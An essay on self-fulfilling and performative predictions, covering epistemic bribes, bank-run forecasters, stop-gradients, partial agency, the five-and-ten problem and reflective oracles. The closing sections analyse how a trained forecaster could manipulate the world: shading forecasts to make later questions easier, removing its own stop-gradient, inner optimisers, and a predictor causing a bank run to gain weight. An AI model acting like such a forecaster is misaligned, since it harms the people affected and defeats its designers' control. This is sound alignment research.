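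The result is the same if we count all the propositions that can be built from the descriptions with "or". The honest Emily's average penalty is then about 0.25, and the bribed Emily's is 0.5 because she is exactly right about half of these propositions and completely wrong about the other half. Joyce and Weatherson prove that 0.5 is the worst possible Brier score for anyone with coherent credences. They extend the comparison to every proper scoring rule that rewards moving towards the truth, treats all propositions alike, and gives a proposition and its negation the same penalty.

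They support the wider count with a more ordinary case. Two forecasters predict the week's rain. Ankita expects a single storm, with a 75 per cent chance that it comes on Wednesday and 25 per cent that it comes on Thursday. Bojan expects no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we add up the Brier penalties for each day, Ankita gets 1.125 and Bojan only 1. This total leaves out the prediction that a storm would come at some point that week, which Ankita got right and Bojan got wrong.

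However, Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their result covers only bribes that require certainty in a complete and false description. Smaller bribes can still improve expected accuracy. In their example, Ankita gives one event its true chance of 0.9 and another its true chance of 0.5. If she raises her credence in the first event to 0.91, the second becomes certain, and she can then be certain of it. This reduces her expected penalty for the two propositions from 0.34 to about 0.09.

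Emily can also gain from a smaller bribe. Suppose she lowers her credence in the visible child to 0.40 and gives each of the others a probability of 0.80, which is then its true chance. If she treats the eleven propositions as independent, her expected penalty over the 2,048 descriptions is about 0.994, slightly lower than the 0.999 for her honest credences. So even if Emily counts every proposition, she has a reason to doubt what she sees, though no longer a reason to deny it completely.

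The wider count doesn't help the bank. With only one uncertain event, it adds "no run" and two propositions that are trivially true or false. The penalty for "no run" always equals the penalty for "run", so every total doubles and the best forecast is still 0.35. A designer also can't assume that a machine's utility will depend on its accuracy about every proposition its forecasts imply, because it depends only on the propositions she scores.

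Joyce and Weatherson can also reply to these remaining bribes in another way. They defend the rule that a person should have the beliefs that best track the truth now, and they distinguish beliefs that *constitute* accuracy from beliefs that *cause* it. This is close to Konek and Levinstein's distinction between states and acts. But when a belief changes the fact it is about, it both causes and constitutes the agent's accuracy, so anyone applying the rule must also decide which facts to hold fixed.

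### What is wrong with accepting the bribe?

Some philosophers may accept that Emily should take a bribe whenever it improves her accuracy. They can argue that if accuracy is what makes beliefs good, she has no reason to refuse a large improvement because one belief gets worse. They can also point out that people often accept similar exchanges. Schwarz, in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, discusses an example from David Christensen in which an amateur with a serious interest in fish meets an expert at a party. The amateur has a device that finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with the expert's. Christensen thinks it would be rational to use the device, and Schwarz is inclined to agree.

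The replacement must also change related beliefs to keep the amateur's view consistent. If he no longer believes that emperor angelfish have green stripes, he may also have to give up the true belief that he once saw a picture of one with green stripes. Using the device still seems reasonable if he learns enough about fish, even though he could lose several true beliefs and acquire a false one. So a general ban on exchanging one true belief for others would be too strict.

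Schwarz thinks Emily's case is different because she can see the child. If she seems to see a child and doesn't suspect a hallucination, but is certain that no child is there, something has gone badly wrong. She could avoid the conflict by believing that she has taken a drug that makes her see children, but she has no evidence for that either. He also suggests that beliefs about whether our senses are reliable matter much more than beliefs about the stripes on fish, so knowing a few facts about which children will come out to play can't make up for no longer trusting her eyes.

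This is also an objection to Konek and Levinstein's explanation. Suppose the ten children will come out whatever Emily believes, and a machine offers to tell her so if she will also become certain that the grass is empty. Accepting the offer seems as unreasonable as before, even though her beliefs no longer affect the children. Konek and Levinstein can still call the resulting state irrational, because her evidence shows that there is a child on the grass. But then it is irrational because she disregards her evidence, regardless of the direction of fit.

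Schwarz's objection seems right about Emily, but it doesn't settle what the bank's forecaster should do. The forecaster isn't denying anything she can see, and she can't work out which forecast to publish from evidence about the bank until she takes her readers' response into account. Her only question is whether to count that response as a gain. Konek and Levinstein's theory doesn't answer it, because they evaluate beliefs as states, and publishing is an act. She could announce 0.35 while privately believing that the chance of a run will be 0.3875, and her private belief would meet their standard perfectly. To get a forecast of 0.40 from her, the designer needs a procedure that applies the same standard to what she publishes.

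### Correcting a forecast while ignoring its effect

Many learning systems improve by calculating how their penalty would change if they made a small change to a forecast, then moving in the direction that reduces it. This rate of change is called the gradient. When a forecast affects the event, the gradient has two parts. For the bank's expected Brier penalty *J*, they are

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \underbrace{2(p-q)}_{\text{correcting the forecast}} + \underbrace{0.25\,(1-2p)}_{\text{changing the event}}$$

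where *q* is the true probability of a run after people have read forecast *p*. At *p* = 0.40 the first part is zero and the second is 0.05, which is why a score-maximiser lowers her forecast. At 0.35 the two parts are −0.075 and 0.075 and cancel.

A *stop-gradient* removes the second part. It is an instruction in machine-learning libraries to treat a quantity as constant when calculating a gradient, even though the quantity may change. If the designer applies it to *q*, the forecaster raises her forecast when it is below the true probability, lowers it when it is above, and has no reason to change it at 0.40. She is not rewarded for moving *q* herself.

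The forecaster can do the same without calculating gradients. Suppose a newspaper covers many similar banks, publishes the same figure for all of them each month, and then counts how many had a run. It uses that frequency as its next forecast. If it starts by announcing that runs are impossible, the figures are as follows:

| month | published forecast | frequency of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3000 |
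| 2 | 0.3000 | 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.3750 | 0.3938 |
| 4 | 0.3938 | 0.3984 |
| 5 | 0.3984 | 0.3996 |

Each correction removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 0.40. If the newspaper starts by announcing that runs are certain, its forecasts approach 0.40 from above, through 0.55, 0.4375 and 0.4094. Each month it tries only to match last month's frequency. A single correction is the same as the path-specific design of Farquhar and colleagues with last month's forecast as the default, because each new forecast is the best one for depositors who have read the old one.

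Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and their co-authors introduced a general account of such corrections in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a predictor *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected penalty on the data its use produces, with those data held fixed. They call it *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected penalty when its effect on the data is also taken into account. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 0.40 and the optimal one is 0.35, while the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.30 is neither.

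They also proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable predictor if the penalty is smooth and sharply curved enough and the world's response is weak enough. For one event and the Brier score, it is enough that a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than the same amount. Alice's promotion is just outside this condition. If she begins with a credence of 0.2, her chance is 0.8, and if she corrects to 0.8, her chance becomes 0.2. She can go back and forth for ever, although a credence of 0.5 would be correct. If she moves only halfway towards her new chance each time, she reaches 0.5 in one step. (Some worlds have no correct credence to reach, however small the steps.)

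### When the starting point decides

The straight line gives the bank's forecaster only one place to settle. On the cubic curve used by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all correct once published. The curve is

$$q(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The correction term is zero at each of the three correct forecasts. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the true probability is lower than the forecast, so the newspaper corrects downwards. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it is higher, so the newspaper corrects upwards. Two newspapers that start on either side of 0.6 therefore move apart:

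| corrections made | first newspaper | second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

The two newspapers began only ten percentage points apart and used the same rule, but one ends up reporting that the banks are fairly safe and the other that they will probably fail. Both reports are accurate by then, and neither newspaper has tried to influence depositors.

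A forecast of exactly 60 per cent is performatively stable, so correcting it would leave it unchanged. But near that point, each correction multiplies an error by about 1.2, so a newspaper that learns from slightly noisy observed frequencies won't stay there. Near 10 and 90 per cent, corrections reduce errors.

On this curve, the score-maximiser would announce that a run is certain, but the correcting newspaper has no preference for extreme forecasts. If it starts at about 8 per cent, the chance of a run when the published forecast is zero, it settles at 10. If it starts during a panic, with a forecast of 65, it settles at 90. A forecast of 10 would be equally accurate and leave depositors much better off, but the newspaper has no incentive to steer towards it.

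Someone therefore has to choose the starting point, or let past events set it. A designer who understands how readers respond can choose a low one. If the agent chooses its own starting point and is scored on the result, it can steer again by picking a start that leads to whichever outcome is easiest to predict. The stop-gradient has to cover that choice too, along with anything else the agent can do to the banks, because an agent that ignores the effect of its forecasts may still have a reason to telephone depositors after publishing them.

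### Does the correcting forecaster maximise expected utility?

Each month, the newspaper picks the forecast with the lowest expected penalty, assuming that runs will be as frequent as they were last month whatever it publishes. It is therefore an expected-utility maximiser relative to a model in which forecasts have no effect. When it settles at 0.40, that model predicts the right frequency of runs but is wrong about what would happen if the newspaper published something else. Under the model, a forecast of 0.35 would have an expected penalty of 0.2425, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.40. Its actual expected penalty would be 0.23875. The newspaper's expected penalty is therefore 0.00125 higher per forecast than it would be at 0.35, but because it keeps publishing 0.40, it never observes the result that would reveal its mistake.

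There are two ways to build such a forecaster. One is to make it believe that its forecasts have no effect. It would then maximise expected utility by its own probabilities, but it would need another explanation for the figures it sees. When the frequency rises from 0.30 to 0.375 after its second forecast, it will probably conclude that the banks have become weaker. If a regulator later asks what share of banks would suffer a run if nobody published anything, it will answer 40 per cent instead of 30. Like the agent that was certain a coin had landed tails, it keeps the false belief by distorting its other beliefs. The false belief is also likely to be unstable, because the forecaster can calculate the strength of its influence from its first two corrections: (0.375 − 0.30)/0.30 = 0.25.

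The other way is for the forecaster to know about its influence but ignore it when choosing a forecast. This forecaster can answer the regulator correctly. It publishes 0.40 even though it knows that 0.35 would have a lower expected penalty. If its utility is its Brier score, then by its own probabilities it isn't maximising expected utility, under either causal or evidential decision theory.

The agent might instead maximise a utility that depends only on the misreporting part of the penalty, (*p* − *q*)². If its beliefs were entirely true, it would then choose 40 per cent on the straight line and be indifferent between 10, 60 and 90 per cent on the cubic curve. This is the kind of agent the designer wants, and it fits expected utility theory without a false model.

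But the designer can't produce this utility by scoring the forecast against what happens to the bank. Any such score has one value if there is a run and another if there isn't, so for a given forecast its expected value is linear in *q*. The misreporting penalty isn't linear, because it contains *q*². The designer could calculate the penalty directly if she knew how depositors respond to every forecast, but she hired a forecaster who understands them because she didn't know this. (Hudson's zero-sum score avoids this problem by using a second forecaster.) So an expected-utility maximiser's utility function can include the right direction of fit, but a designer who observes only forecasts and outcomes can't generally put it there by scoring a single forecaster.

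### Why would one-way optimisation last?

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski discusses agents that optimise in one direction but not the other, such as a predictor that changes its predictions to fit the world without changing the world to fit its predictions. A fully agentic predictor would use any available means to make the two match better. A partial agent seems to treat some of its own effects as if someone else had caused them.

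Demski compares this to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Each player optimises but treats the other players' strategies as fixed, even when they would respond. The forecast of 0.40 is an equilibrium in this sense if we treat the forecaster and the depositors as two players. If the true probability is 0.40, the best forecast is 0.40, and if the forecast is 0.40, the depositors' behaviour makes the true probability 0.40.

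Economists have long compared this kind of player with one who anticipates the response. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If each treats the other's output as fixed, both produce 4 units and earn a profit of 16. If one firm commits to its output first and expects the other to adjust, it produces 6 units and the other produces 3. The first firm's profit rises to 18 because it takes into account how its choice affects its rival. The bank's forecaster likewise takes into account the effect of her forecast when she publishes 0.35.

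This comparison also shows why a partial agent might not remain one. Demski asks why an agent would keep optimising in only one direction when optimising in both would improve its results. If the firm that treats its rival as fixed learns that it could earn 18 instead of 16, it has a reason to change its method. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy within the game, but a player could still gain by playing a different game in which it could commit first.

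Whether a forecaster has the same incentive depends on its design. If it believes that its forecasts have no effect on the outcome, it expects to gain nothing by taking such effects into account. By its own calculations, 0.40 is already the best forecast, and rewriting itself to publish 0.35 would worsen its score. It will stay as it is until something corrects its model. If it knows about its influence and wants a low Brier penalty, it can tell that a better score is available, so it has a reason to remove the stop-gradient if it can. If it values only the match between its forecast and the true probability, a lower Brier penalty gives it no reason to change.

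Selection by readers can also push forecasters to fit the world to their predictions. Suppose readers compare the Brier scores of two newspapers in separate but similar towns, and one publishes 0.40 for its banks and the other 0.35. The second newspaper scores better, but by so little that each would need to publish about 80,000 forecasts before the difference in their averages was twice its standard error. In towns where forecasts have more influence, and the true probability is 0.16 + 0.60*p*, the rivals would publish 0.40 and zero. Their expected penalties would be 0.24 and 0.16, and about 90 forecasts each would be enough. Readers who follow the better record would soon be relying on a newspaper that always announces that runs are impossible. One-way optimisation can therefore last a long time where forecasts have little influence, but where they have a lot, anyone who selects forecasters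 by their scores will tend to select against it.

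## What happens when the agent has to predict itself?

The bank's forecaster affects the bank only through people who read her forecast, so a designer can remove the effect by hiding the forecast. But a designer can't hide an agent's predictions from the agent, because it needs them to choose what to do. If the agent is part of the world it predicts, its own choice is one of the events it must predict, and the prediction may change the choice.

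*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold every possible version of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is like Alexei because a computer could run any of the worlds it considers, but no computer could run AIXI itself. Emmy lives inside her world and is made of the same material. Her predictions are events in that world, and others may be able to read them. A complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

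Alexei can also list his acts separately from the states of the world, as Savage's theory requires. For Emmy, a full description of the world already includes the act she takes. To choose well, she needs to know what her other acts would have brought about, even though she doesn't perform them in that world.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It is convinced that if it took the ten, it would end up with nothing. The table compares it with an agent that knows better:

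| | mistaken agent | well-informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| predicted result of taking the five | $5 | $5 |
| predicted result of taking the ten | $0 | $10 |
| choice | five | ten |
| result | $5, as predicted | $10, as predicted |

Every prediction that the mistaken agent tests comes true, however often it faces the choice. Scored on those predictions, it would get the same perfect score as the well-informed agent, even though the mistaken agent loses five dollars every time. Accuracy on tested predictions therefore doesn't guarantee good choices.

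A little doubt might be enough for the agent to correct its mistake. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the ten was worth taking, trying it once would cost an expected $4.90 and give a 1 per cent chance of an extra $5 on each later choice. The trial would be worthwhile if the agent expected more than 98 later choices. If the agent is certain that the ten is not worth taking, no number of later choices makes the trial worthwhile.

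Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can reach this false conviction by correct reasoning about its own program. Their agent looks for proofs about how much money it gets if it takes each bill. If it finds a proof that the five brings more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The argument then runs as follows:

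1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the five.
2. It will then have $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It won't have taken the ten, so the second half is true as well.
3. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.
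5. The agent therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

The agent has to search long enough to find the proof, but further thinking won't help it. The statement it has proved, "if it takes the ten it gets nothing", is true of any agent that doesn't take the ten. The agent needed to know what would happen if it took the ten.

Probabilities lead to a similar problem. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns probability zero to taking the ten, so its probability of getting $10 given that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero. Allowing some uncertainty makes this probability well defined but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly in many other ways, so it concludes that going right leads to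 disaster and therefore goes left.

People also have odd ideas about acts they won't perform. If you ask someone who is about to take the ten what would happen if she took the five, she may say she would have to be blind to do that. This is harmless because she still ranks the five below the ten. The mistaken agent's error costs it money because it ranks the better act below the worse one.

### Making the agent test its predictions

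One remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, as the rules for decision markets do. If the agent picks a bill at random in one choice out of a hundred, it will take the ten about once in two hundred choices, find that it does receive $10, and start choosing the ten. After that, it earns an average of $9.975 per choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to foresee when it will experiment. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

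But random trials show only what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A single random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off is worth punishing. If the agent concludes that stealing is profitable and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this in the program and won't hire the agent.

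Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, require tests without requiring randomness. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

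- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Let the ten-dollar bill be worth 1 and the five-dollar bill 0.5. The mistaken agent estimates that it will get 0.5 each time, while one hypothesis recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. The agent can't use a proof to reject this hypothesis. It has to test it by taking the ten, and whenever it does, it gets 1 as predicted. The agent must therefore eventually raise its estimate to 1, and to avoid overestimating its reward, it must take the ten almost every time.

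Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer use an auction to prove that such agents are possible. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than it can afford. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited total. Suppose the hypothesis that favours the five always bids 0.5, and the one that favours the ten starts with nothing and receives 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/12 in the third and 1/16 in the fourth. It then has about 0.52, which it bids to win the auction. It receives 1 and can afford to bid 1 from then on. A hypothesis that recommended the five but promised 1 would lose 0.5 whenever it won with a bid of 1, and would soon run out of money.

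This theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take. An example shows why. Option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would think B was worth 1 and choose B instead, so no agent can both know the value of each option and choose the better one. Judged by what it missed, the agent does badly whichever option it takes. A is clearly better if we count only what the agent gets, because B has never paid anything to an agent that chose it. The auction-based agent learns to take A almost every time.

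The guarantees apply only in the long run, and only to the reward for the present decision. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Its tests also share some of the weakness of random trials, since a theft committed as a test may go better than habitual theft. The theory solves the five-and-ten problem for an agent that can try the ten repeatedly, but offers no guidance for an agent that will choose only once.

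### Predicting one's own choice

The trouble began with an agent that knew what it would do, so we might forbid agents to predict their own choices. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that rational agents already obey this rule, because nobody can deliberate about an act while assigning it a probability. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) sets out and criticises two of their arguments.

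One argument starts from the idea that an agent's probability for an event is the rate at which it would bet on it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of someone choosing between red and white wine at dinner. Suppose red is worth £1 more to her than white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she orders white. She should buy it at any price below £9, because she can then order white and collect. She should buy a similar ticket on red at any price below £10. Her betting rates are therefore 0.9 for white and 1 for red, which can't both be her probabilities because they add up to 1.9. The rates reflect what she can gain by making the bet come true rather than how likely she thinks each choice is.

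The other argument is that these probabilities would be useless. The expected utility of ordering red depends on what will happen if she orders it, and the formula does not include the probability that she will.

The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. A friend who knows the diner well can put the chance that she orders red at 0.8, and she can accept that figure even though she wouldn't bet by it. The uselessness argument also fails when someone else is predicting the agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the player who wants a match faces an opponent who has predicted her choice and acted on it. If she thinks she has a 0.7 chance of choosing heads, she should expect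 the opponent to have chosen tails with the same probability, so tails is her better choice. Joyce worked with Allan Gibbard on a version of causal decision theory for cases in which an agent's act is evidence about its circumstances.

Hájek argues against the ban in general and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends it against Rabinowicz. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the ban and the best argument for it. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think the thesis has a valid core and that part of the dispute is about words.

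Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives an account of how an agent can both predict and decide what it will do. Whether you will lose a match and whether to lose it are separate questions, which you answer with different kinds of reasons. Evidence that your opponent is stronger bears on whether you will lose, while a wish to save your strength for the next match bears on whether to lose on purpose. Neither answer can replace the other. Even if you are sure that neuroscientists with a chip in your brain will make you decide to go for a walk, you will not walk intentionally until you make that decision.

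Hieronymi also distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that your decisions can't affect it. If a genetic condition gives you a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. By contrast, a woman whose best friend assures her that she will decide to adopt a child is certain that she will, because she trusts the friend, though she hasn't yet worked through the reasons. The adoption still depends on her decision. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, her confidence in the friend's prediction can only grow.

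On this account, a self-prediction causes trouble only when it conflicts with what the agent thinks it should do. Professor Procrastinate, a standard example in this literature, has strong reasons to write a review but predicts that he won't. He can decline the invitation to write it, or make a bet that forces him to finish. Either way, he treats his future choice partly as a fact to work around.

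I find this convincing about people, who can be certain that they will take the ten and still see why it is the better choice. But the argument assumes that the agent can already tell what each act would lead to. The mistaken agent also weighs its reasons and acts on them. A ban on predicting its own choice would also be hard to enforce. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so if it knows its own program, it also knows what it will do.

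### Predictions that make themselves false

Alice wants a promotion from an insecure boss. When her chance of getting it fell gradually as her confidence rose, she could be accurate with a credence of 0.5. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) makes the boss stricter. He will promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and will not otherwise.

| Alice's credence | outcome | accurate credence | Brier penalty |
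|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | promotion | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.49 | promotion | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | no promotion | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | no promotion | 0 | 0.64 |

No credence is correct once she holds it, because her chance jumps from 1 to 0 at a credence of 0.50. If her chance changed continuously with her credence, the two would be equal somewhere. Demski and Garrabrant compare such cases to mapping an unfinished road for builders who will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else.

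Michael Caie proposed in 2013 that an agent in this position should choose the credences that would be most accurate if it adopted them. For Alice, this means a credence of 0.5 that she will get the promotion and 1 that she won't. Her penalties are 0.25 and 0, compared with 0.25 each if she gave both a credence of 0.5. But the credences Caie recommends add up to 1.5, so his rule requires her to violate the laws of probability.

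Campbell-Moore shows that the rule can also require negative credences, or different credences in two logically equivalent sentences, and that what it requires depends on how we measure accuracy. She suggests rejecting the rule and having Alice use her current credences to judge how accurate others would be, which is close to Konek and Levinstein's proposal to evaluate beliefs as states rather than acts. This avoids the strange results but leaves Alice with no credence she can settle on. With a credence of 0.5 she can see that 0 would be accurate, but once her credence is 0 she can see that 1 would be.

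Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the rational response to a similar puzzle is to suspend judgement. This may not work for Alice if suspending judgement means having no credence. She would then lack a credence of at least 0.5, so the boss would promote her, and she could work that out.

### Random answers and accuracy in the long run

The boss's rule works only if he can tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.4999. Fallenstein and colleagues remove this precision. They describe a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.5. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 0.5.

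Now take a program that queries the oracle with this question about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the answer were always yes and would always output 1 if it were always no. The oracle can be right only by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is the case in which a random answer is allowed. If Alice's boss had to use such an oracle to read her mind, Alice could have an accurate credence of 0.5. Her expected penalty would still be 0.25, but only because the promotion would have a 50% chance of happening.

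Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, and that agents can use one to maximise expected utility in a world with other agents like themselves. They assume that each agent already has a correct model of what its acts would cause, so their agents never face the five-and-ten problem. The oracle is also far beyond what any real computer can compute. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its answers, so that each is eventually right.

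*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable algorithm, though it gives good answers only in the long run. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and treats them as prices in a market. The main requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

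Suppose that each day the algorithm must set a price for the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.80". If the price stayed at 0.79, every sentence would be true, and a trader could buy each one for 0.79 and collect 1. If it stayed at 0.81, every sentence would be false, and a trader could sell them at a profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that the prices approach 0.80. They get so close that the algorithm can't predict which side of 0.80 a given price will fall on, and it assigns each sentence a probability of about 80 per cent. It therefore can't classify individual sentences correctly, but a trader can't exploit its errors without limit.

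Logical induction handles self-defeating predictions, but it doesn't show what would happen if an agent acted differently. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note that an agent maximising expected utility with probabilities from logical induction would still misjudge acts it doesn't take, unless it also chose at random.

### A desire not to maximise expected utility

A desire can undermine itself in a similar way. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz imagines an agent whose only desire is not to maximise expected utility. It seems that all its options must then be equally good, so whatever it does maximises expected utility, and its desire can't be satisfied.

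If the agent also likes apples, its expected utilities have no consistent values. Suppose it must choose between an apple and a banana. It gets a utility of 1 from having the apple and 3 from choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility.

| option assumed to maximise expected utility | value of the apple | value of the banana |
|---|---|---|
| apple only | 1 | 3 |
| banana only | 4 | 0 |
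| both | 1 | 0 |

Every row contradicts its own assumption. Alice has a credence but can't have an accurate one, whereas this agent has no well-defined expected utility for at least one of its options. Answering at random doesn't help, because it requires a tie, and in a tie both options maximise expected utility, as in the last row. Expected-utility theory can't accommodate this agent's desire, which is about which options maximise expected utility, even though von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions seem to allow an agent to value anything.

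### Several predictions that would each come true

A prediction can also leave the agent with too many correct answers. Suppose two people have savings in the same bank. Each gets 6 by withdrawing them. If both leave their savings in the bank, each gets 10, but someone who leaves them there alone gets nothing. Both depositors consult the same reflective oracle about what the other will do. It can give any of three consistent predictions:

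| predicted chance that the other depositor stays | what each depositor does | expected result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | 10 |
| 0.6 | stays with probability 0.6 | 6 |
| 0 | withdraws | 6 |

If both depositors rely on a prediction that everyone will stay, or both rely on one that everyone will withdraw, that prediction is correct. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. The choice of oracle therefore determines what happens to the bank. The depositors must also share an oracle, because if one oracle predicts that everyone will stay and another that everyone will withdraw, a depositor who trusts the first may be left with nothing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify.

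Learning from experience doesn't determine the outcome either. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that two of their auction-based agents playing each other can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. In the bank example, both depositors staying is one such pattern, because each gets 10 rather than 6.

A predictor can use the same freedom to control a single agent. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes whichever bill a trusted predictor says it will take. Either prediction would be accurate, so the predictor decides how much money the agent gets. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent still determines how it responds to predictions. If it takes the ten whatever it hears, the predictor can be accurate only by predicting the ten.

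The bank's depositors may not be so firm, and the forecaster may have no preference about what they do. If it wants only to be correct, it has no reason to prefer one of the three correct forecasts on the cubic curve (10, 60 and 90 per cent) over the others. If it picks one at random, the average chance of a run is about 53 per cent. If it publishes the first correct forecast it finds, the order of its search determines which one, much as the starting point does under repeated correction. A designer could tell it always to publish the lowest, which would keep the chance of a run at 10 per cent, but she would then be using the forecaster to influence what happens to the bank.

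## Does training for accuracy produce an agent with no stake in being right?

In the cases so far, someone has stipulated what the forecaster wants, such as a low Brier penalty. A developer can't write a goal directly into a trained system, and instead starts with a neural network with random parameters, gives it questions, and adjusts the parameters step by step so that its answers score better. The score determines the adjustments, but it doesn't settle what the finished system will pursue, if anything.

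Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but an animal with a thorn in its foot tries to escape the pain and knows nothing about genes. A forecaster trained on the Brier score might likewise come to want a low penalty, something that usually accompanied a low penalty during training, or nothing at all. Whether it has a stake in the bank's survival depends on what, if anything, it came to want.

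### Scoring one answer at a time

In supervised learning, the developer has a recorded answer to each question and trains the network to match it. Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that this method does little to encourage a network to manipulate later questions.

Suppose a network could slightly distort its January forecast in a way that adds 0.01 to its January penalty but makes February's question easier, reducing February's penalty by 0.10. An agent minimising its total penalty would do this. But supervised learning compares the January forecast only with the January outcome, so the correction weakens whatever parts of the network distorted the forecast. February's correction strengthens the parts that answered the easier question well, which need not be the parts that made it easier. Demski compares the parts that only answered the question to parasites, because they benefit from the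 manipulation without incurring the January penalty. The manipulation might survive if the same parts happened to do both, but he considers that situation fragile.

A forecaster that averages many hypotheses, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, works in a similar way. Suppose one hypothesis, the manipulator, shades forecasts to make later questions easy, and another free-rides on the result. Whenever the manipulator shades a forecast, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 and the free-rider gives it 0.7. They do equally well on the easy questions that follow. Even if the manipulator starts with nine times the free-rider's weight, the free-rider overtakes it after 15 such rounds. The manipulator's weight keeps shrinking until it can no longer move the published average enough to affect events.

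Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards. A reinforcement learner rewarded for low penalties could discover that shading its January forecasts lowers its February penalties. Demski says supervised learning may therefore sacrifice some accuracy, which he counts as an advantage because the purpose is to make the forecasts fit the world.

### How the incentive could return

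Demski followed up readers' comments on this argument with a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which he relates to oracles and inner optimisers. An inner optimiser is a trained system, or part of one, that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. It could restore the incentive because a single structure would both make later questions easy and exploit them. *Partial Agency* points out that other parts of the network couldn't readily share the benefit without understanding the plan, so the corrections would keep strengthening the optimiser. The optimiser might also answer every training question well while valuing something other than accuracy.

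The lone forecaster gained by making the world easier to predict, but competition inside a forecaster can create a different incentive. Suppose rival predictors gain or lose weight according to how their probability for the actual outcome compares with the average. If the average probability of a bank run is 0.05 and one predictor's is 0.50, a run multiplies that predictor's relative weight by ten. If the predictor can also cause the run, it gains weight by bringing about an outcome its rivals thought unlikely.

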